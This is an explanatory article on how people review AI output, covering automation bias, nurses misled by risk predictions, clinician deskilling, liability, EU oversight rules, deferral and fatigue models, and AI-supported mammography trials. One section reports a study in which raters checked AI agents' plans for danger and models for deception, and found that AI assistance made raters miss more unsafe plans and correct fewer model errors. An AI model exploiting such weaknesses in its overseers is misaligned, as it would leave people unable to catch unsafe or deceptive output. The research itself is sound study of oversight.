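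The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have thought the review was thorough. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to see what the reviewers left in. Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the trial's 117 records. The department could reasonably call the remaining errors tolerable, but it could not count on its doctors to catch a wrong abbreviation that did matter.

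### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the reviewer's difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system for failures and take over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for failures because of the vigilance decrement. Taking over requires skill and a current understanding of the process, and both fade in someone who rarely does the work.

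Bainbridge also saw that even an alert operator can't check a computer's decisions by making them herself if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than she does. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her argument about watching fits some AI work better than others. It applies closely to a safety driver in a self-driving car, who may have a second or two to react after hours of uneventful driving. A discharge summary or a mammogram stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can look again. Her other point, about people judging decisions they could not have made themselves, applies to both kinds of work and becomes more serious as AI improves.

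### Following the machine and trusting its silence

The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission (following a wrong output) and errors of omission (missing what the AI did not flag). A reviewer has to question the AI's output to prevent the first, but to prevent the second she has to search everything the AI did not flag, which may be most of the original job.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) show how an AI can lead people into errors they would rarely make alone. They asked 175 students to classify images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI labelled 60 images and mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten images, but only 5% of the images with the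 reverse proportions (60% dark, 40% light), which the AI labelled correctly.

Automation bias made these students perform worse, but they still rejected 71% of the AI's wrong labels. Asked afterwards how often the AI was wrong, they estimated 22% on average, close to the actual 17%, but a reviewer who knows the error rate still doesn't know which outputs to doubt.

In two follow-up experiments, the researchers compared an AI that raised false alarms with one that missed the disease. Participants were about equally willing to follow both. But the second AI displayed a "negative" label, so these experiments provide little evidence about how people respond when a system displays nothing.

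### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who review the output of an AI that is nearly always right are also looking for something rare.

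Part of this is reasonable behaviour. Suppose an AI gets one letter in 200 wrong, and the doctor notices something odd about a letter. Even if such oddities are ten times as common in wrong letters as in right ones, the chance that this letter is wrong is only about 5%, because far more letters are right than wrong. If she investigates every oddity, she will find nothing about 19 times out of 20, and after some months she may stop investigating.

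A better AI improves safety less if reviewers then catch a smaller share of its errors. In the earlier medication example, the better AI reduces the share of all orders that are wrong and get past the pharmacist from 0.6% to 0.15%, if she stays as alert as before. If the rarity of errors lowers her catch rate from 70% to 30%, the share falls only to 0.35%. Patients are still safer than before, but by much less than the AI's own test results would suggest.

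### Nurses and a misleading percentage

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little from it. Even a reviewer who is trying hard can anchor on the AI's answer. She reads the evidence with that answer in mind, so ambiguous signs seem to support it.

The engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University found something similar among nurses, as they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In their experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to ten. They had either no AI help, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, AI annotations highlighting relevant signs in the patient's data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

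Participants performed well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who were not. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that participants no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger fall would mean that they were more concerned about the patients who were not heading for an emergency.

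The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. On those cases, seeing a misleading prediction led the nurses to make errors too, so showing them the prediction increased the error correlation described in the previous section. A hospital that had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have seen that they had different weaknesses and wrongly expected each to make up for the other's.

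Despite the annotations, participants followed the AI's prediction even when the highlighted data did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the bar "swept everything else away". Participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong. The researchers do not think that participants were lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI.

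The losses were larger than the gains, but nurses may still do better with the AI overall. The losses would outweigh the gains only if more than about a third of predictions were misleading, assuming that every prediction was as helpful or as misleading as the extremes and that all cases mattered equally. A stronger reason for concern is that nurses using the AI may do well on average yet lose a few patients they would have saved without it.

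Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore want organisations to test people and AI together before deployment, using cases where the AI does well, cases where it is mediocre and cases where it fails, and to report the results separately. They call this Joint Activity Testing. They admit that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and they have an interest in its success because they are developing software for it. But their experiment is a good argument for the method, since testing the people and the AI separately would have given the wrong answer. A hospital would also need to know how often each kind of case arises, because the joint test measures how badly things go when the AI fails but not how often it will fail.

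### Loss of practice and loss of evidence

Bainbridge expected skills to fade when people stopped using them, and there is now some evidence of this with medical AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to find polyps. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall. If lost skill accounts for even half of it, a hospital that keeps endoscopists partly as a safeguard against AI errors is weakening that safeguard by using the AI.

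Reviewers can also learn the AI's mistakes and repeat them without it. After Vicente and Matute switched off their simulated AI, students who had been told nothing about its accuracy still misclassified 19% of the images it had always got wrong, compared with 3% of the mirror-image ones.

Following an AI's advice can remove the evidence that the advice is wrong, so experience may not correct such errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half much less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, so in principle they could have discovered that the labels were wrong.

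| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Untreated patients each physician saw, on average | 3 | 13 |
| Recoveries to expect among 30 patients | 19 | 14 |
| Average rating of the drug (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |

(The middle two rows were calculated from the published rates.) The physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered, which made the AI look right. The physicians' rating of the drug was almost exactly correct for the "lowly sensitive" group, where they had left many patients untreated and could compare them with the treated ones. In the "highly sensitive" group, they had only about three untreated patients for comparison. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

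The setting was artificial, since real doctors would know something about the disease and could read published trials. But the mechanism does not depend on the setting. A hospital that never operates on patients whom its AI classifies as low-risk won't find out how many of them needed surgery until they come back ill.

### 416 people checking AI's answers

AI companies also rely on human reviewers to notice when an AI lies, makes unsafe plans or gets facts wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Depending on the item, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, whether a model was being deceptive, or which factual answer was correct. The team took the most common answer among three raters as the verdict of a "committee".

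Committees without AI help were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%. The committees' errors were also less similar to a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than Sonnet's were to those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

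The team then tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could change.

| Committee | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
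| Without help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| Without help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Sonnet's help hardly changed the committees' overall accuracy, so a company that measured only accuracy would have concluded that the help was harmless or slightly useful. But the committees agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, which adds little to what Sonnet already provides, and corrected it less often when it was wrong. The share of all items on which the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. As a result, even someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would have been right on only about 72% of items, down from 78%.

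AI help also changed the kinds of error people made. Committees reviewing a dataset of detailed plans for AI agents missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's candidate answers, and 15.1% with Gemini's smaller questions. With either kind of help, they got better at clearing the safe plans. This is a bad trade if missing an unsafe plan does far more harm than delaying a safe one.

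The rarity of errors can't explain these results, because the AI models were wrong about more than a third of the items. The raters also weren't deferring to a ranking, because nobody told them which candidate Sonnet had ranked first. Yet when that candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection dataset and 16% in one about people's preferences. Presumably the answers that Sonnet ranked highest also seemed most plausible to the raters. Gemini's smaller questions were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96% of these questions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

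Shi and colleagues also looked for a rule for deciding, item by item, whether to believe the person or the AI. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always believing the better of the two.

The comparison between raters with and without AI help is observational. The team collected the judgements in separate studies in July and August 2026, and no records show that it assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. In two datasets, the assisting models could not search the web, although the versions used to set the AI's score could. This may partly explain why accuracy fell by 26.3 points on one of these datasets, a set of factual questions, when raters had Sonnet's help. The raters were also not experts. But corrections fell by similar amounts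 with two models and two kinds of help, and the nurses showed the same pattern in an experiment designed to test for it.

### Who gets the blame

A reviewer who suspects an error must also decide whether to act on the suspicion, and this depends partly on what happens to her if she is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports mock-jury research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. According to *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), many people are wary of AI in medicine yet assume it is never wrong.

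The action threshold from the earlier section shows how this could affect a doctor's decisions. Let *q* be her probability that the AI is wrong. If only the patient matters and both possible errors do equal harm, she should overrule the AI when *q* is above 50%. Suppose, though, that being wrong on her own would be twice as bad for her as being wrong along with the AI. Her personal threshold is then 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. When *q* is between 50% and 67%, overruling the AI would be better for the patient but worse for the doctor.

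This would not always lower accuracy. In four of the seven medical studies in the previous section, clinicians overruled the AI too often, and a little pressure to agree might have helped them. But fear of a lawsuit discourages doctors from overruling the AI when they have noticed a decisive sign as well as when they are merely stubborn. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate for longer than mock jurors, so their verdicts may differ. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can change their view of the doctor's decision, which gives hospitals and courts a fairly easy way to reduce the problem.

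Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two studies by Choi and colleagues (2026) of how people react when patients are harmed in hospital. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI had played a part than when only a human doctor had. The second study compared three ways for a doctor to work with AI: playing a limited oversight role while the AI did the main task, reviewing the AI's output, or making an independent assessment and combining it with the AI's. People blamed the hospital least when the doctor had made an independent assessment.

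Together, these findings suggest that a hospital benefits from having a doctor visibly involved, while the doctor may be safest if she agrees with the AI. Unfortunately, a doctor who signs nearly everything satisfies both incentives. The independent assessment that people preferred would be a real safeguard, but a hospital could also reduce complaints by describing an ordinary review as collaboration.

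In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended. It also wanted hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be held responsible if they require doctors to use a product that causes harmful errors (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). There is a good case for moving some of the liability to whoever chose the system. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* reports a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas that expecting physicians to rely on AI to minimise errors could make both burnout and error prevention worse. But protecting doctors who follow the AI would do nothing for those who overrule it, and could widen the gap in legal risk between them. A law that protected any reasonable, documented decision would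 avoid this.

### Warnings, first answers and evidence without a verdict

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the AI makes errors. Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and told another group the equivalent, that 80% were correct.

| What students knew | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same images after the AI was switched off |
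|---|---|---|
| "20% are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The warning did not make students reject correct advice, since their results on the other images were about the same in all three groups. But the benefit was statistically clear only in the second half of the trials with AI, and only between students who heard "20% are wrong" and those who heard nothing. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. In the third experiment, participants with a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. A warning about a specific weakness, such as that the AI misses wrist fractures, might help more than a warning that it is wrong 5% of the time, because a radiologist would then know where to look.

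Another remedy is for the reviewer to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues propose testing this, citing work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on ways to make people think before they accept advice. Answering first protects the reviewer from anchoring on the AI's judgement and keeps her in practice. The hospital can also record both first answers and learn who tends to be right about what. But the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the AI saves her little or no time.

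Answering first can also replace too much trust in the AI with too much trust in one's own answer. Clinicians answered first in all seven medical studies, and in four of them they overruled the AI too often. The studies did not compare different orders, so they can't show that answering first caused this. But they give no reason to expect that answering first would make the combined system perform as well as the AI alone when the AI is more accurate than the clinician.

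The reviewer could instead see the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Shi and colleagues report a finding by Jain and colleagues (2026) that people checking facts relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. The nursing experiment only partly supports this. Annotations alone affected the nurses in the same direction as a prediction did, but less strongly, so both the harm from a bad AI and the benefit from a good one were smaller. An AI can still mislead people by highlighting the wrong part of a chart. This remedy seems most suitable where reviewers can judge the evidence themselves and easily look beyond what the AI selected.

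None of these remedies makes errors less rare. Airports deal with the rarity of weapons by inserting images of fake ones into real baggage scans, and a hospital could add known errors to some of the drafts its doctors review. This would keep doctors in the habit of finding errors and measure the share they catch, which counting their edits does not. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and before a document reached a patient, software would have to remove any planted errors the doctor had missed.

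### What the law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

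These duties were originally due to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, in August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

AI Frontiers criticises Article 14 for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions. This is slightly unfair, because Article 14 mentions automation bias and says that overseers should be able to remain aware of it. But awareness is a weak defence. The students who were not told the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate quite well, but they still followed it when it was wrong.

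Vicente and Matute go further and argue that current laws do not define adequate supervision or how anyone would ensure it. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor, give her an override button and remind her about automation bias, and she might still catch only 27% of the errors that matter. Two people who separately confirm a face match may make the same mistake if both start from the match the system proposed. Regulators could instead ask for evidence of the share of errors that overseers catch, measured with planted errors or with joint tests of the kind Morey, Rayo and Woods propose. This would be harder to enforce, because an acceptable rate depends on the use, but it would show whether the overseer is preventing harm.

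### Where review works

Human review can still be useful. The doctors in the emergency department removed most of the invented statements. In UK breast screening, a second reader and a panel reduced both misses and false alarms. The endoscopists looking for colorectal lesions did better with AI than either did alone. In the study by Shi and colleagues, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently.

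AI drafts that people review can also be better than documents people write by themselves. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 patients with and without a language model. Judges rated the AI drafts that physicians had edited as more correct than the notes written without AI (4.38 against 4.20 out of five) and more complete (4.23 against 4.03). The unedited drafts were slightly more complete (4.34), so the physicians had apparently cut some useful information. That loss is minor for a hospital choosing between AI drafts and notes written without AI.

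In several of these successes, the reviewer had information that did not come from the AI. The emergency doctors had met the child, and the second reader in breast screening looks at the whole mammogram. The nurses also had independent information, the patient's vital signs, but they read it while the red bar was on the screen. Independent information is therefore not enough if the AI's answer influences how the reviewer interprets it.

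It also helps if the reviewer gains from finding an error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers noticed the problem with the invented rulings. They had no stake in the filing, and finding false citations in it would help their client. Most hospitals have nobody in that position, but they could assign a few reviewers to find errors in documents that other doctors have already signed, and judge those reviewers by how many errors they find.

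## How to divide the work between people and AI

A hospital worried about its reviewers can also change who looks at a case first and who sees which cases. Each of the four main arrangements lets through different errors.

| Arrangement | Work left for people | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person reviews | Checking and correcting | Plausible mistakes and omissions in the draft |
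| A person decides, then sees the AI's answer | The whole task | Correct warnings that she rejects |
| Both judge separately and someone else settles disagreements | The whole task, plus the disagreements | Cases that both get wrong |
| The AI decides clear cases and passes on the rest | The unclear cases | Cases that the AI gets wrong with confidence |

A draft influences the person who reviews it, and so can AI marks on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

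If the radiologist decides first, the hospital can choose to warn her only when she has cleared a scan that the AI rates as highly suspicious. These warnings can prevent some of her misses but none of her false alarms.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, an AI and a radiologist judged mammograms separately. Together they found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study also tested the AI as a third reader beside two radiologists who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any scan above a set risk score went to a panel for review, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This gives another chance to catch a cancer that both radiologists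 missed, but the panel can still dismiss a correct flag.

The fourth arrangement saves the most human time because nobody looks at the clear cases. In the extreme form, the AI decides every case. Sánchez cites a trial of an AI that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the result. Among 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If such a system wrongly clears a patient, the disease can be caught only at the next examination or through symptoms.

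Many workplaces let staff consult an AI when they like but don't otherwise divide the work between them. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is old and the trial covered only six cases, but the results suggest that workplaces still need to decide who does what, even when staff have access to a good AI.

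### When should an AI pass a case on?

Mou and colleagues trace deferral, in which an AI passes a case to a person, to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow let the machine refuse to answer, which engineers call the reject option. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs *d*. The expected cost of answering is 1 minus the machine's confidence in its best answer, so the machine should refuse when

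confidence < 1 − *d*

If a refusal costs a tenth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same cost, whoever deals with the case afterwards. But some characters are so smudged that a clerk can't read them either, and passing those on achieves nothing. Research on "learning to defer" therefore replaces the fixed cost with the person's own chance of being wrong. A case that the AI keeps adds an error if the AI is wrong, and a case that it passes on adds one if the person is wrong. The total is lowest if the AI passes on a case whenever

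Pr(person is right on this case) ≥ Pr(AI is right on this case)

Under this rule, an AI may keep a case when its confidence is only 60%, because people do even worse on such cases. It may also hand a case to a person when its confidence is 97%, if the person would be right 99% of the time, perhaps because she can examine the patient.

To train such a system, developers can give it one extra answer, "pass". They show it past cases with the right answer and the expert's answer, and reward it for giving the right answer or for passing when the expert was right. The system learns which kinds of case the expert handles well. The expert's overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for her answers to individual cases, because she may get the same cases wrong as the AI.

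The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad and human time as free. Let *h* and *a* be the chances that the person and the AI are right, *H* the harm from an error and *V* the cost of the person's time. Passing the case on is then worthwhile if

(*h* − *a*) × *H* > *V*

The left side is the harm that the person's greater accuracy prevents. If errors do little harm, the AI should keep many cases that a person would judge slightly more accurately.

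### The same case at 9 a.m. and late at night

Suppose an AI gives its reading of a scan a 90% chance of being right. A fresh human reader is right about 95% of such scans and a tired one about 85%. At 9 a.m., when the reader is fresh, the AI should pass the scan on, because that cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 5%. Late at night, when the reader is tired, it should keep the scan, because passing it on would raise the chance of an error to 15%. For 500 such scans in the morning and 500 late at night, the policies compare as follows:

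| Who decides | Morning errors | Night errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the AI | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Always the person | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| The person in the morning, the AI at night | 25 | 50 | 75 |

A hospital that knew only the reader's average accuracy of 90% would see no difference between her and the AI.

If an error does harm worth 1,000 and a reading costs 5, the morning reading prevents harm worth 50, so it is worth doing unless her time costs more than 50.

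Fatigue changes who should decide only when the AI's confidence lies between the tired reader's accuracy and the fresh reader's, here between 85% and 95%. Screening data suggest a drop smaller than these ten points. The Norwegian radiologists' sensitivity fell by less than three points between the 10th and 150th case, so for readers like them, a rule that allowed for fatigue would reassign few cases.

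Unequal harm can reverse the decision made at night. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that the scan is healthy, so there is a 10% chance of disease, and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that each reader's accuracy is the same for diseased and healthy scans. Counting a false alarm as 1, the expected harm is:

| Decision | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| The AI clears the scan | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
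| The AI recalls the patient | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| A tired reader decides | 0.15 × (2 + 0.9) = 0.435 |
| A fresh reader decides | 0.05 × (2 + 0.9) = 0.145 |

A 10% risk is above the action threshold, so the AI's best choice is to recall every patient at that risk, although nine out of ten don't need it. The tired reader can tell many of the sick patients from the healthy ones, so she does less than half as much harm as recalling everyone would, although she is wrong more often than an AI that clears everyone. The hospital should therefore pass these scans to her even late at night, unless her time on each one costs more than about half as much as a false alarm.

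These comparisons leave out the option of keeping the scan for a rested reader in the morning.

### FALCON and a curve of tiredness

FALCON, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, estimates how tired a person is from the number of cases she has handled. Her accuracy first rises as she warms up. After its peak, it falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

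Here *n* is the number of cases she has handled, *m* is the number at which she has fallen halfway from peak to floor, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. Cases the AI handles do not tire her, and she recovers only between sessions.

Each case passed to a person makes her slightly less accurate on later ones, so comparing her with the AI on the current case is no longer enough to decide who should handle it. The AI may do better to keep a case on which she is slightly more accurate, so that she is fresher for one on which she is much more accurate. FALCON learns by trial and error when to do this, while keeping the share of cases she receives within a set limit.

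Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume the person never tires. The table shows accuracy averaged over every possible division of the work, from the person handling all cases to the AI handling all of them.

| Images | Best method that ignores fatigue | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Colon tissue | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Emotions in photographs | 63.3% | 64.4% |
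| Mouse bone | 84.6% | 86.1% |

On the everyday objects, FALCON's lead grew to five points when the person tired very quickly, with accuracy falling from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. The lead shrank to less than one point when the person barely tired. In that case, no division of the work did better than using whichever of the two was more accurate, presumably because the person stayed above 80% accuracy while the AI was right only 65% of the time.

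All the people in these tests were simulated. For the colon tissue, their accuracy peaked at between 90% and 100% and then fell towards a floor of 60% to 70%, and half of that drop came by the 25th to 50th case. Few real specialists can decline that far and that fast. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced their own curve with the fall from 78% to 66% in mammogram reading discussed earlier, and FALCON again did best. But they applied that curve to simulated readers of colon tissue.

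The simulation also assigned errors at random, so images that were hard for the AI were no harder than others for the person. Real people and AI systems often struggle with the same images, so the simulation probably exaggerates how much a hospital would gain by giving people the cases that are hard for the AI.

### Inferring tiredness from recent results

Mou and colleagues, whose method appeared in November 2026, do not assume any particular curve. Their system stores information about the session so far, and decides whether to pass a case to the expert based on the image, the case's position in the session and whether she was right about the most recent cases passed to her. If she starts making errors, the system can pass her fewer cases.

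One test used simulated experts whose accuracy changed in the same way that three real people's accuracy had changed as they labelled pictures of animals and vehicles. The table shows how often the expert and the AI together gave the right answer.

| Simulated expert | Method that ignores time | New method | New method without recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| B | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
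| C | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all of the gain came from learning in advance when each expert tended to do badly. Using the experts' recent results as well added less than half a point. Recent results helped more when an expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for a while, but still added at most about 0.6 points.

Replaying these three people's real answers gave similar gains (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although the smallest could be due to chance. This is better evidence than a simulation, but there were only 200 answers per person, and the task was labelling pictures, where mistakes harm nobody.

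In a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day, the method also did better than one that ignores time. The fatigue pattern came from a study of radiology residents, but Mou and colleagues exaggerated it to make the differences between methods visible. The result therefore can't show how much a hospital would gain from tracking its radiologists' actual fatigue.

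Recent results would be hard to use in much medical work. A breast-screening service may not learn of a miss for two years, which is too late to adjust for the radiologist's fatigue. A hospital could instead try a fixed timetable, with the AI keeping slightly more cases after a certain hour. A simple version of the method, which used a separate deferral rule for each point in the session and no recent results, did about as well as the full version on the pictures and the chest X-rays. Neither research team has tested its method with clinicians at work, so a hospital would have to run its own trial first.

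### MASAI: fewer readings and more cancers found

Researchers have tested simpler arrangements on hundreds of thousands of women in breast cancer screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest randomised trial, MASAI, in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support.

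The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Every scan had at least one human reader, and the AI score mainly determined which scans got a second.

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to switch on the AI's marks only after reading the image themselves. The team wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias", so that the radiologists would miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

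Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, including interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those found between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
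| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The service with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The team had decided in advance to accept AI support if the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than usual. The rate was 12% lower, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The service with AI therefore met the limit, but these results don't show that it prevents interval cancers.

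The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the difference in interval cancer rates corresponds to only about 11 fewer women. Some of the other 65 or so cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. Somewhat reassuringly, the AI did not increase the number of low-grade cancers found in the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths.

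MASAI is strong evidence that a Swedish screening service can safely do without most second readings. But it used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists, who recalled few women by international standards, so other services may get different results.

### PRAIM: a warning after the first decision

The German study PRAIM covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use software with AI support. This software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", which warned radiologists when they cleared a scan that the AI had classified as highly suspicious.

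Eisemann and colleagues, whose team included staff from Vara, which sells the software, estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The software's safety net showed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them and found 204 cancers as a result. They rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

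PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose which software to use. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the group without AI contained more of the suspicious scans. Their reasons for switching had little to do with the AI itself. For a time, the AI software could not enlarge all four images at once, and it did not share annotations well with colleagues' software.

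Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, which changed the results considerably. Before adjustment, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers and led to 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 without AI. Screening with AI found more cancers both before and after adjustment, but its recall rate was slightly lower only after adjustment. More than half of the estimated increase in cancers found consisted of cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, a larger share than in MASAI. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI of a benefit to patients, although it covered more women, radiologists and types of machine.

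### What tests of the AI alone would have missed

When researchers test an AI on old mammograms and it flags a woman whom the doctors did not, they often can't tell whether she had cancer, because nobody examined her further at the time. In MASAI and PRAIM, doctors could recall such women and find out.

Testing the AI alone also doesn't show what people do with its output. The Swedish radiologists were told to recall every woman in the AI's highest risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group. Hernström and colleagues think this helped keep false alarms down. The increase in cancers found was larger in the full trial (29%) than among the first 80,000 women (20%), possibly because the radiologists were learning how to use the AI.

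In Germany, the tag "normal" may have led radiologists to look less carefully at scans. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with that tag. In the group without AI support, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI had also classed as normal, which is almost twice the rate. The difference could also be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software.

This matters for a scenario that Eisemann and colleagues calculated, in which nobody reads the scans tagged normal. Readings would fall by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the service would still find about 17% more cancers than without AI. The calculation subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but it can't subtract any that they missed because of the tag. It therefore can't establish how many more cancers the service would find if people read those scans without the tag.

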